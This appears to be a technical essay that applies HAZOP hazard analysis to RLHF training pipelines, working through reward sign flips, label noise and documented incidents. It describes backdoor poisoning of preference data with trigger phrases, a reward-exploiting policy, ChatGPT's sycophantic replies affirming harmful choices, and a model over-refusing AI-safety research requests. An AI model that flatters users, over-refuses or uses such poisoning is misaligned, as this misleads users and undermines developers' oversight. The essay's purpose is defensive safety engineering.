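| Sign of the reward | REVERSE | A programmer changes code that negates the reward | Training favours the lowest-scoring answers | Read samples during the run | Check the sign on known answers before each run |
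| Distance from the starting policy | MORE | Developers set β too low | The policy exploits the reward model's mistakes | Have people compare its new answers with its old ones | Stop at a set KL divergence |
| Timing relative to the reward model | LATE | Nobody retrains the reward model as the policy changes | The reward model scores kinds of answers it never saw | Test it on the policy's latest answers | Collect fresh labels on a schedule |

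Most of these causes are ordinary practices that developers have good reasons to follow. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from the Playground, a page where people try out OpenAI's models. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends taking answers from several models because raters learn little from comparing answers that are nearly the same. Lambert describes a typical labelling contract of about $500,000, in which the developer narrows its goals and methods during the early batches and discards much of that early work.

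Rating scales also vary. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, from 1 (strong preference for answer A) to 8 (strong preference for answer B). Developers usually convert such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" labels before training the reward model. If the conversion software treated high numbers as favouring A, it would reverse every label without crashing.

As an example of hasty labelling, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes an early summarisation model that mostly copied lines from the document, which later researchers attributed to low-quality feedback. The rows on signals draw on OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models on reward signals from various sources, and that the signals' relative weights shape the models' behaviour.

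### When raters agree too much

A tired team might skip MORE agreement because it sounds like good news. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* tells developers to discard pairs with less than 70% agreement. With three raters and two answers, the vote can only be 3–0 or 2–1, and 2–1 is 67%, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs.

How many pairs would that remove? In a unanimous vote, all three possible pairings of the raters agree. In a split vote, only one of the three does. If u is the share of votes that are unanimous and a is the average agreement between two raters, then

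a = u + (1 − u) / 3, so u = (3a − 1) / 2

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, the filter keeps about 59% (u) and discards the other 41%. Some of what it discards would be careless votes, which it is meant to remove. The rest would concern matters on which people really differ, such as how blunt to be with someone who has made a bad decision.

The reward model then has no examples of these choices, but it still has to score the answers. Training only on unanimous votes also tends to spread the scores apart. When raters split 2–1, the loss is lowest if the more popular answer leads by log 2, or about 0.69 points, but when they are unanimous, a bigger lead always lowers the loss.

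This also affects fine-tuning, because doubling every gap between scores has the same effect as halving β in the formula for the optimal policy. The policy can move further from its starting point than the developers intended, even though nobody has changed β. A team looking only at the fine-tuning node would record the setting as correct. Subtracting the average score, which the *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends, does not help because it leaves the gaps unchanged.

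Tests of the finished model would be unlikely to reveal this. The model would probably do well on questions where people agree on a good answer, and contested questions have no agreed answer to grade it against. A single firm reply to a contested question would not stand out, so a tester would have to ask many such questions, repeat each several times, and notice that the model always took the same side. Even then, the tester would have no reason to suspect a filter applied months earlier.

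An engineer could quickly count the discarded pairs by topic. The worksheet gives developers a reason to investigate how much harm the filter does, but to measure that harm they would have to train one reward model with the split votes and another without them, then compare the resulting policies.

### When nobody reads the answers

Applied to time per comparison, the guideword NO describes the case where a language model writes the label and no person spends time on it. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* puts the cost of this at a tenth of that of human labeling, with 85% to 90% agreement with people. At that rate, people would have chosen the other answer for 50,000 to 75,000 pairs in a set of 500,000.

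As with raters' mistakes, these labels matter most if they mostly favour one trait, such as the labelling model's own style, because the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the policy. If developers then use the same language model to grade the finished policy, the same bias raises the test scores. Red-teamers who read the answers themselves are more likely to notice the trait, but only if it seems odd to them.

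*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a suitable safeguard. Its researchers train a reward model on "silver" labels from language models, test it against "gold" labels from people, and then find and label new pairs that resemble the ones it got wrong. A thousand human comparisons would cost $2,000 to $5,000 at the prices above, so this is one of the cheaper actions in the worksheet.

A HAZOP team would then ask how the gold set could fail. Raters might secretly use a language model to fill it in, or it might contain only pairs that are easy to judge.

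### When the hazard is already familiar

Applying AS WELL AS to the features that raise the score quickly identifies answer length as an additional feature. Developers already know that longer answers can score higher, so the guideword adds nothing new about length. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a penalty if the correlation between length and score exceeds 0.3, the point at which length accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores.

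The guideword may still be useful for asking what else raises the score. Lambert points out that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and more into one number, along with the rater's culture and interface. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives no such threshold for a confident tone or for agreeing with the user. A team could list such features for a regression like SEAL's, but the list would depend on what its members could think of, since the guideword supplies none of the features.

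### Rows that lead nowhere

Two rows in the table identify no hazard, and both were quick to dismiss. If the policy writes no answers, the raters have no work and someone soon notices the problem. If raters take longer than planned, the labels cost the developer more but are probably no worse.

REVERSE is hard to interpret for a prompt mix. It could mean that rare topics become common and common ones rare, or that the prompts are ones no user would send, but OTHER THAN already covers both. It could also mean that someone starts with existing answers and writes prompts to fit them. Such prompts would be tidier than real ones, which is perhaps worth a separate row. A study leader would do well to limit discussion of REVERSE to a minute.

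### 176 deviations and 15,400 pairs

Sixteen parameters and eleven guidewords give 176 deviations. If the share worth interpreting fell within the 4% to 60% range from the three robot projects, the team would have between 7 and 106 deviations to interpret.

The number grows quickly if two deviations can occur together:

176 × 175 / 2 = 15,400 pairs

Of the 15,400 pairs of deviations, 880 apply two guidewords to the same parameter, and some of those are impossible, such as MORE and LESS of the same thing at once. The other 14,520 pairs involve two different parameters.

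Published trials suggest very different estimates of how long this would take. Pumfrey's five-person avionics team needed roughly an hour to cover one data flow with six failure classes, or about ten minutes per deviation. The other two rates in the table come from his braking-system study and from Guiochet's work on the SAPHARI robot.

| Pace | Person-time per deviation | 176 deviations | 15,400 pairs |
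|---|---|---|---|
| SAPHARI, one analyst | Under 2 minutes | Under 6 hours | Under 520 hours |
| Avionics, team of five | About 50 minutes | About 150 hours | About 12,800 hours |
| Braking system, two researchers | About 4 hours | About 700 hours | About 62,000 hours |

The middle estimate is probably the most realistic for a first study. It would mean about ten three-hour meetings, plus time to draw the diagrams and follow up the actions. A company that spends $500,000 on a single labelling contract could afford this, provided it does not have to repeat the study every time the pipeline changes. Examining all the pairs at the same pace would take one person more than six years of full-time work.

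A team could instead pair only the rows where it had found a hazard. The 13 such rows in the worksheet make 78 pairs, or about 65 person-hours. This shortcut leaves out any combination of changes that are harmless on their own. OpenAI describes testing many small adjustments to a model separately and then combining them into one update. It thinks that changes which had each looked beneficial may together have made GPT-4o sycophantic. An update can also combine more than two changes, and taking the 176 deviations three at a time gives 893,200 combinations.

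Choosing pairs of parameters that act on the same quantity seems more promising. Anything that spreads the reward model's scores apart interacts with β, as the formula for the optimal policy shows, and every signal added to the reward interacts with the weights of the others. This method would find only the interactions that someone can write down as a formula, and it may miss many others.

### Language models as analysts

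AI could do some of this work. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report generating about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes for a process plant. At that speed, a model could fill in all 176 rows in about 18 minutes and all 15,400 pairs in just over a day. Schweidtmann (2026), in *ChemE-as-Code*, had AI agents draft a preliminary design for an ammonia plant, including its HAZOP, for $224 in model charges. No independent engineer has reviewed that design, and Schweidtmann says a HAZOP still needs a team.

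In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a study for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a portable system for producing drinking water. They split the task into several prompts, gave the model worked examples, and had experts on the system review the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. They see the model as an aid in the early stages of hazard identification and think other parts of the work still call for caution.

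In their experiment, Lee and colleagues found that a low share of the models' scenarios were valid and that the safeguards were heavily biased towards procedures. For RLHF, that bias would mean many rows recommending that raters take more care, and few recommending a program that stops the run when obviously better responses lose. At the validity rates they measured, only 38 to 74 of 200 rows would be valid, and a person who spent two minutes on each row would need nearly seven hours to check them all.

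Newer models write better rows than theirs did but still have trouble ranking them. *SAFARI* tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on hazards from unrequested drive force in a car. The models almost always identified who was at risk, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for matching the experts' account of how the hazard arose. A valid account that differed from the experts' could also score low. The best score for the overall risk class was 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

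Asking the models to reason step by step raised the share of hazards they wrongly classed as needing no special safety requirements from 14.9% to 41.0%. If that carries over to RLHF, a model might write a good row about discarded votes and then mark the hazard as unimportant. OpenAI and others have since released stronger models, which may do better.

The complexity of the system matters too. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked an early version of ChatGPT 78 questions about a water heater. As they made the heater more complicated, the share of answers containing something correct and useful fell from 83% to 56%, and the share containing an error rose from half to about two-thirds. That model is long out of date, but a training pipeline is much more complicated than a water heater.

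Even a good AI draft could make the engineers who work from it worse at their own part of the analysis. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers who start from an AI's analysis adopt its view of what counts as a failure and are quicker to doubt hazards it left out. Siddique estimates that they spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking what the AI wrote and the rest looking for what it missed. These figures are assumptions in a formal model, not measurements, but the concern is reasonable.

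An easy remedy is for the team to write its own rows first and then ask a language model for additions, which removes much of the narrowing in Siddique's model. Developers should probably also avoid using the model they are training, or a close relative of it. If training has led a model to overlook something, the model may leave the same thing out of the worksheet.

### Four questions for a real failure

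A documented training failure gives a rough check on whether the worksheet is any use. The same four questions apply to each one:

1. Which row covers the failure?
2. Would a team without hindsight have written that row?
3. Would a safeguard have followed, and would it have worked?
4. How did people actually find the fault?

A row covers a failure only if it identifies the cause. "The reward is wrong" would apply to nearly every failure and give a developer no useful information. If identifying the cause requires two rows together, the failure counts as a miss for a team that examined deviations one at a time. If none of the 176 combinations leads to the cause, the method has failed even with the benefit of hindsight.

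Hindsight is harder to remove, since the worksheet was written after the failures. The best available check is to look for evidence from before each failure, such as a published account of the cause or a mention of the parameter in the developers' own description of their pipeline. It also helps to ask whether the guideword's plain meaning is enough to suggest the failure. The row on signal weights does poorly on this second test. LESS plainly means that somebody turns a weight down. A signal can also lose influence because developers added others, but that idea comes much more easily to someone who has read OpenAI's account.

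Each safeguard must be one that the developers would plausibly have adopted at the time. Checking a sign before each run takes almost no effort. Delaying a release because of a hypothetical hazard is expensive, and managers may refuse. Often the developers already had the right kind of safeguard, in which case a HAZOP would have helped only if the team had asked how that safeguard could fail.

How people found the fault shows how much the worksheet could have helped. If an engineer noticed it by reading a few answers the next morning, the worksheet could have saved a day's computing. If users found it after release, ordinary testing had missed it, and a worksheet row that led to a working safeguard would have been far more useful.

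## A reward with its sign reversed, and preference labels the wrong way round

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report a training failure that fits the guideword REVERSE almost exactly. The team was training OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Raters read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the most positive and happy one. The team instructed them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its tone was cheerful.

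While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The instruction to raters had a good purpose, but it had also given the reward model a clear example of the worst possible answer. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

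### Why the text stayed fluent

Ziegler and colleagues explain that reversing the reward normally makes a model write nonsense, but this bug also reversed the KL penalty. They don't print the faulty code, and their explanation is easiest to follow if "the reward" means everything that training maximises, including the penalty. Reversing all of it would reward the policy for moving away from natural language, and reversing the penalty a second time would restore its correct sign.

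They describe the result as a model that sought negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. In the notation used earlier, this means maximising

−E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

The optimal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(−r(x, y) / β). Gibberish remains unlikely because the starting policy almost never writes it, but among fluent answers the lowest-scoring ones become the most likely. When the researchers removed the penalty in a separate experiment, the fault was obvious because the model wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

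Some routine checks would not have caught the reversal. The team rescaled its reward model to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting policy's text, and reversing the sign changes neither. The quantity being maximised would also have risen during the run, as it does when training goes well.

As a safeguard, Ziegler and colleagues suggest something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the assembly line. With it, any rater could have stopped the training. This works only if raters see the policy's answers while it trains. They did in the project's "online" runs, for which OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the model wrote the answers. But the researchers planned to collect labels in batches in future, so raters would see new answers only after each run. That would be too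 late to stop it, so someone else would have to read samples during training.

### The arithmetic of a flipped label

The sign of the reward can be correct while the labels behind it are wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, model this in two steps: a rater forms a true preference, and then a distraction or a malicious change may flip the record. Let p be the probability that the true label favours answer a over answer b, and e the probability of a flip. The probability that the recorded label favours a is

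(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The first term covers labels that favoured a and stayed that way, and the second covers labels that favoured b and flipped. If p is 0.8 and e is 0.25, the result is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores equals the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). These flips therefore reduce the gap from 1.39 to 0.62. The table shows other values of e for the same true preference.

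| Flip probability e | Recorded preference for a | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −1.39 |

If fewer than half the labels are flipped at random, the preference weakens but does not reverse. With enough labels, a reward model would still rank the answers correctly, and fine-tuning can magnify even a small gap between their rewards. If β is 0.1 and the starting policy finds both answers equally likely, the optimal policy favours answer a by about a million to one with clean labels, and by about 490 to one when a quarter of them have flipped.

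Flips that all fall on one topic are much worse than random flips. At an error rate of 10%, random flips shrink every gap of 1.39 to about 1.05. If the flipped 10% are instead all the medical labels, the gap for medical answers becomes −1.39, and the policy learns to give bad medical answers.

Xu and colleagues tested label flips that depended on each pair's content. They trained a small language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Accuracy in the table is how often the trained policy ranked clean test pairs correctly. The win rate is how often another language model rated the trained policy's answers above those of the model before DPO, with ties counted as half a win.

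| Labels flipped | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on HH_Golden | Win rate on HH_Golden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 84% | 30% |
| 30% | 55% | 73% | 21% |
| 40% | 52% | 59% | 27% |

On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only five points, yet the policy went from usually beating its starting point to usually losing to it. A developer who monitored only accuracy might have let that run continue. The win rate on UltraFeedback did not fall steadily, so the size of this effect depends on the data. Xu and colleagues' method, which estimates how likely each label is to have been flipped, kept accuracy on HH_Golden above 98% throughout. But they generated the flips with the same general kind of formula that their method fits, and real labelling errors may not follow such a formula.

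### Disagreement and error

It is hard to estimate e in practice, because raters can disagree without anyone making a mistake. In the GPT-2 project, two raters picked the same continuation out of four 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers who had set the task agreed only 62% of the time.

Agreement is higher when raters choose between two answers, though agreement by chance is higher too. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked 16 experts to compare long research reports. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and 57.8% of the 5,651 comparisons were unanimous, close to the 57% predicted by the formula for three raters in the worked analysis. The researchers had already removed the weaker reports, which made the choices harder. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between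 people was close to 80%, while language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The models may make fewer slips, or they may only have similar preferences.

Many disagreements between annotators are also milder than a reversal. Among five annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of disagreements were between one who called a tie and one who picked a winner.

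Asking the same person twice gives a better idea of how often people slip. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side 68% of the time: 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If everyone had a fixed preference and slipped at the same rate on both occasions, the agreement would be

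(1 − e)² + e²

Setting this equal to 0.68 gives e = 0.2. That is probably too high, since switching to "about the same" also counted as a disagreement and some people may have changed their minds.

*RLTHF* (2025) describes a more drastic test, in which the researchers reversed every preference label that differed from a model's. These made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic, and 20% of those in a set of summary comparisons. DPO improved models more with the revised labels than with the original ones. The researchers conclude that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced. This is plausible, although labels that match one model's outputs may also be easier for another model to learn.

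### Deliberate flips

An attacker can choose which labels to flip. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, imagined a dishonest provider of training software that reverses a customer's labels on one topic. They used 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which contained hate speech, and flipped some or all of the labels in that quarter. When they flipped all of them, one reward model's test accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Both gave higher rewards to text on the targeted topic, and the small language models trained against them also changed their behaviour.

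The fall in accuracy is small because the other three-quarters of the labels were unchanged. If a model is right 65.7% of the time on every topic, and its predictions then reverse on a quarter of the test pairs, its overall accuracy is still 57.9%. A developer could easily blame a drop of that size on noisy data.

An attacker can hide the change further by tying it to a phrase. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) added "What do you think?" to the prompts in the altered pairs. One attack swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of the pairs, prioritising pairs whose answers were similar in overall quality so that the swaps would be harder to spot. Another rewrote 3% of the preferred answers to mention a company or political subject. Across 22 models, the average increase in such mentions when the phrase was present ranged from under 1 to 82 percentage points. Without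 the phrase, most of the models behaved almost normally. Larger models were not reliably safer. The attack worked better on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 than on the 7-billion one, but for Llama 2 the smaller version was more vulnerable.

Research on deliberate flips is at an early stage. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that, in a simplified form of DPO, flipping one label shifts the training signal by an amount that does not depend on the policy's current state. This makes it easier for an attacker to plan which labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of flips, including ones an attacker has chosen.

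### Would a HAZOP have caught the sign flip?

Guidewords do best on the four questions for a real failure in this case. REVERSE, applied to the sign of the reward, covers the cause exactly, and the word's plain meaning is enough to suggest it. A team wouldn't need to know about the incident, only to think that a programmer might get a minus sign wrong. However, a team that followed SHARD, or BSI's advice on programmable electronics, might have dropped REVERSE from its guidewords.

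The team would probably have been less successful at predicting the consequence. Ziegler and colleagues say that such a flip usually produces incoherent text, so a team in 2019 might have written "gibberish, obvious at once" and given the row a low priority. The team would also have had to consider the sign of the penalty and remember what the raters' instructions said about explicit text to predict fluent obscenity. A team that studies deviations one at a time has no particular reason to combine these.

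Even a low-priority row could have led to the worksheet's simple check of the sign before each run. The check would have to cover the number that training uses, because checking only the reward model's output would miss a reversal later in the code. A check before the run would also miss a reversed penalty, because the penalty is zero until the policy starts to change.

The researchers found the fault themselves as soon as the run ended, and they do not report that it affected any users. So a HAZOP could have saved them at most one training run.

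### Unit tests and reading samples

Ordinary engineering checks would probably have worked just as well. A unit test runs a piece of code on an input for which the correct result is known, and programmers often run the same tests before and after reorganising code to check that its results haven't changed. A test that required a cheerful continuation to receive a higher reward than an obscene one would have caught the reversed sign. A short trial run would have been better still, using an untouched copy of the reward model to check whether the policy's answers improved. Reading ten samples after the first hour of the run would also have been enough, but no one was awake to do it.

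Reading samples has also exposed wrong labels. Argilla, which makes software for inspecting datasets, sorted the answers in UltraFeedback by rating and browsed the top ones. Some had the highest possible score, 10, alongside a highly negative written critique. The company narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. The training data for Zephyr, a publicly released model, had the same mismatch.

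Browsing is less likely to find a reversal on a single topic. If that topic makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 50 labels has a 39% chance of including any of its labels. The reader would also have to notice a reversed label among the ordinary disagreements. If people agree about 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's raters did, the reader would disagree with 13 or 14 of the 50 even if none were reversed.

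Guidewords may be more useful for this kind of fault, though the helpful one here is PART OF, which prompts the team to consider whether only some of the labels are reversed. The worksheet's safeguard against reversed labels was to mix in pairs with an obvious winner, and PART OF gives the team a reason to include such pairs for every topic. Twenty pairs on each of 100 topics would cost $4,000 to $10,000 at the prices quoted earlier.

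These pairs have to stay realistic. In the GPT-2 project, the labelling company hid pairs with agreed answers among the real ones, but it had built those pairs from the starting policy's text. As the policy changed, raters could have learned to recognise them. Pairs with obvious answers also cannot be used to identify raters who are persuaded by convincing wrong answers, because those raters still label the obvious pairs correctly.

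None of this would reveal labels that an attacker had tied to a secret phrase, unless a test pair contained that phrase. The standard guidewords do not cover who might want to cause a deviation, although HILLS added PERTURBED for data that an attacker has altered. Developers can check for altered labels without knowing the phrase or the topic if they keep the raters' original records where the training software cannot change them, and compare those records with the labels that reach the reward model. This comparison would expose a dishonest platform or a faulty conversion program, but not a dishonest rater.

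## The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic

In April 2025, a change to OpenAI's rewards reached ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, whereas the reversed reward in the GPT-2 project had spoiled one overnight run. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

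The model had become sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* collects some replies that users shared. One user made up a story about sacrificing three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley, and ChatGPT assured him this was not wrong. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

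OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, dated 2 May, it explained that the update had changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it calls this an early assessment. Outsiders cannot check the explanation because OpenAI does not give the weights of the reward signals or explain what the primary signal measured.

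### What the tests showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had listed among the things to check by hand.

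No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the process. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI says it red-teams frontier models and risky new products, but does not say whether anyone red-teamed this update.

A less obvious weakness of the A/B test was that it was poorly suited to detecting answers that users liked too much, though it could still detect answers they disliked. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had just added the same ratings to the reward. If training teaches a model to flatter people for a thumbs-up, the flattery will improve its test results too. A HAZOP team that filled in the detection column carefully might have noticed this, since doing so only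 requires comparing what the safeguard measures with what the training rewards.

### Would a HAZOP have led to the missing test?

Two rows of the worksheet match OpenAI's explanation. AS WELL AS, applied to the signals combined in the reward, covers the added ratings, and LESS, applied to the signals' weights, covers the weakened primary signal. Since the explanation involves both deviations, the case counts as a miss for a team that examines one deviation at a time. This scoring is strict, because the AS WELL AS row alone leads to a test for flattery, which OpenAI lacked.

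The team would also have had to use the previous version as its design intent and compare the update with it. OpenAI added the ratings on purpose, so if the team had used the new pipeline as the intent, the ratings would have been part of the design and the team would have recorded no deviation.

A team without hindsight could plausibly have written the AS WELL AS row. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes a 2022 warning from Anthropic that RLHF "may actively incentivize models to retain" sycophancy. The team would have been less likely to write the LESS row, because "less" does not readily bring to mind new signals diluting an old one.

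The worksheet's safeguard was to test for flattery with and without the new signal, and to make passing the test a condition of release. OpenAI could easily have run the test. Making it a condition of release would have been a bigger change, because at the time OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It might well have treated a sycophancy test the same way.

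People found the fault only after release, through users' complaints and two days of monitoring. A working safeguard would therefore have been much more useful here than in the GPT-2 project.

### Changes that looked beneficial separately

OpenAI suspects that a combination of changes caused the harm. Such harm is hard to identify with HAZOP, which usually examines one deviation at a time, and examining deviations in pairs might not have helped either.

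To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and that each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer's score. The starting policy is equally likely to produce either answer, and β is 0.1.

| Changes included | Lead of the candid answer | What the optimal policy prefers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Candid, by about 22,000 to 1 |
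| Any one | 0.6 | Candid, by about 400 to 1 |
| Any two | 0.2 | Candid, by about 7 to 1 |
| All three | −0.2 | Flattering, by about 7 to 1 |

A team that looked only for a switch to flattery would approve every change and all 15,400 pairs of changes in the worksheet, and so miss the problem. If it measured how far each change reduced the candid answer's lead, it would see that three such changes together could cause the switch. This works only when the effects roughly add up, and the effects of OpenAI's changes may not have. For example, the company says that memory, which is not among the worksheet's 16 parameters, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase.

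Testing the finished update is simpler than predicting how its changes will interact, because one test covers them all together. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch but did not test for sycophancy. A HAZOP team therefore needed only to recognise flattery as a hazard worth testing for, and one worksheet row was enough for that.

Combinations whose harm nobody has thought to measure remain difficult. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists a similar problem as a possible source of misalignment, in which training examples look harmless individually but teach something harmful in aggregate. In a milder case that it reports, an imbalance between existing sets of safety data made a model refuse too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to stylistic features of the prompts and corrected the balance. A team could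 find that fault by applying the guidewords MORE or LESS to the proportions of the datasets, though someone would have to experiment to learn which proportions were safe.

### The decision to launch

Some testers had already sensed the hazard, so finding it was only part of the problem. OpenAI also had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few people thought it felt wrong. OpenAI launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

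A HAZOP team can only recommend actions, so it could not have stopped the launch, but its worksheet might have made the testers' unease harder to dismiss. If a row had already linked the new ratings to flattery, the testers' comment that the model seemed "slightly off" would have been a reason to run a specific check, such as showing the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. HAZOP also assigns each action to a named person, so the managers could have asked that person for the result, though they could also have accepted a promise to look into it later.

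Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early, and publish known limitations with each update. The new rule on blocking is probably the most important change because it addresses the decision that failed, but it depends on managers following it when a popular update is ready to launch.

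### Measurements since the rollback

OpenAI's next generation of models scored better on sycophancy. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 under *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, where lower is better.

Sycophancy has not gone away, though. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products as of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and on average every model agreed with participants and flattered them. There was no trend towards more sycophancy over time. The count of considerations is a rough measure, since a good plan deserves more support than opposition, but that is unlikely to explain the result for all 102 models.

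*When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) reports a test in which four models answered questions about dementia care under different levels of social pressure. The researchers scored each answer against seven criteria.

| Pressure | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (lowest) | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Level 2 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
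| Level 3 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Level 4 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Level 5 (highest) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

At level 4, every model scored within 0.6 points of its level 1 result. A company that tested only those two levels would have concluded that pressure hardly mattered and missed Mistral Large's sharp drop at level 5. A HAZOP row that recommends a flattery test therefore needs to specify how much pressure to apply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released newer models, which may resist pressure better.

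### Goblins in the reward

A year after the sycophancy incident, OpenAI disclosed another fault in a reward signal, with much less serious effects. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The cause was a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers with creature words over answers to the same problems without them.

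The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in all other responses. Yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from the Nerdy training, and that reusing the models' answers as training data can reinforce such habits. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it showed the habit too.

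The guideword AS WELL AS, applied to the features that raise the score, covers this fault, but a team could not reasonably have been expected to list "goblins" in that row. The team could have recommended searching for any word that appears unusually often in high-scoring answers, which does not require guessing the word. The worksheet covers the spread of the habit less well, because none of its rows traces how the policy's answers enter the training data for a later model.

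### A grader that could read the model's reasoning

Anthropic disclosed a fault that the worksheet does not cover. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic generally avoids training against this reasoning, because a model rewarded for it can learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes it less useful as evidence. But a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating computers through a graphical interface, office tasks, and some science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to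 keep secrets.

None of the 16 parameters describes the grader's input. Adding one that does lets an analyst find the fault directly by applying the guideword AS WELL AS. In this case, the choice of parameters mattered more than the guidewords, as Guiochet had warned.

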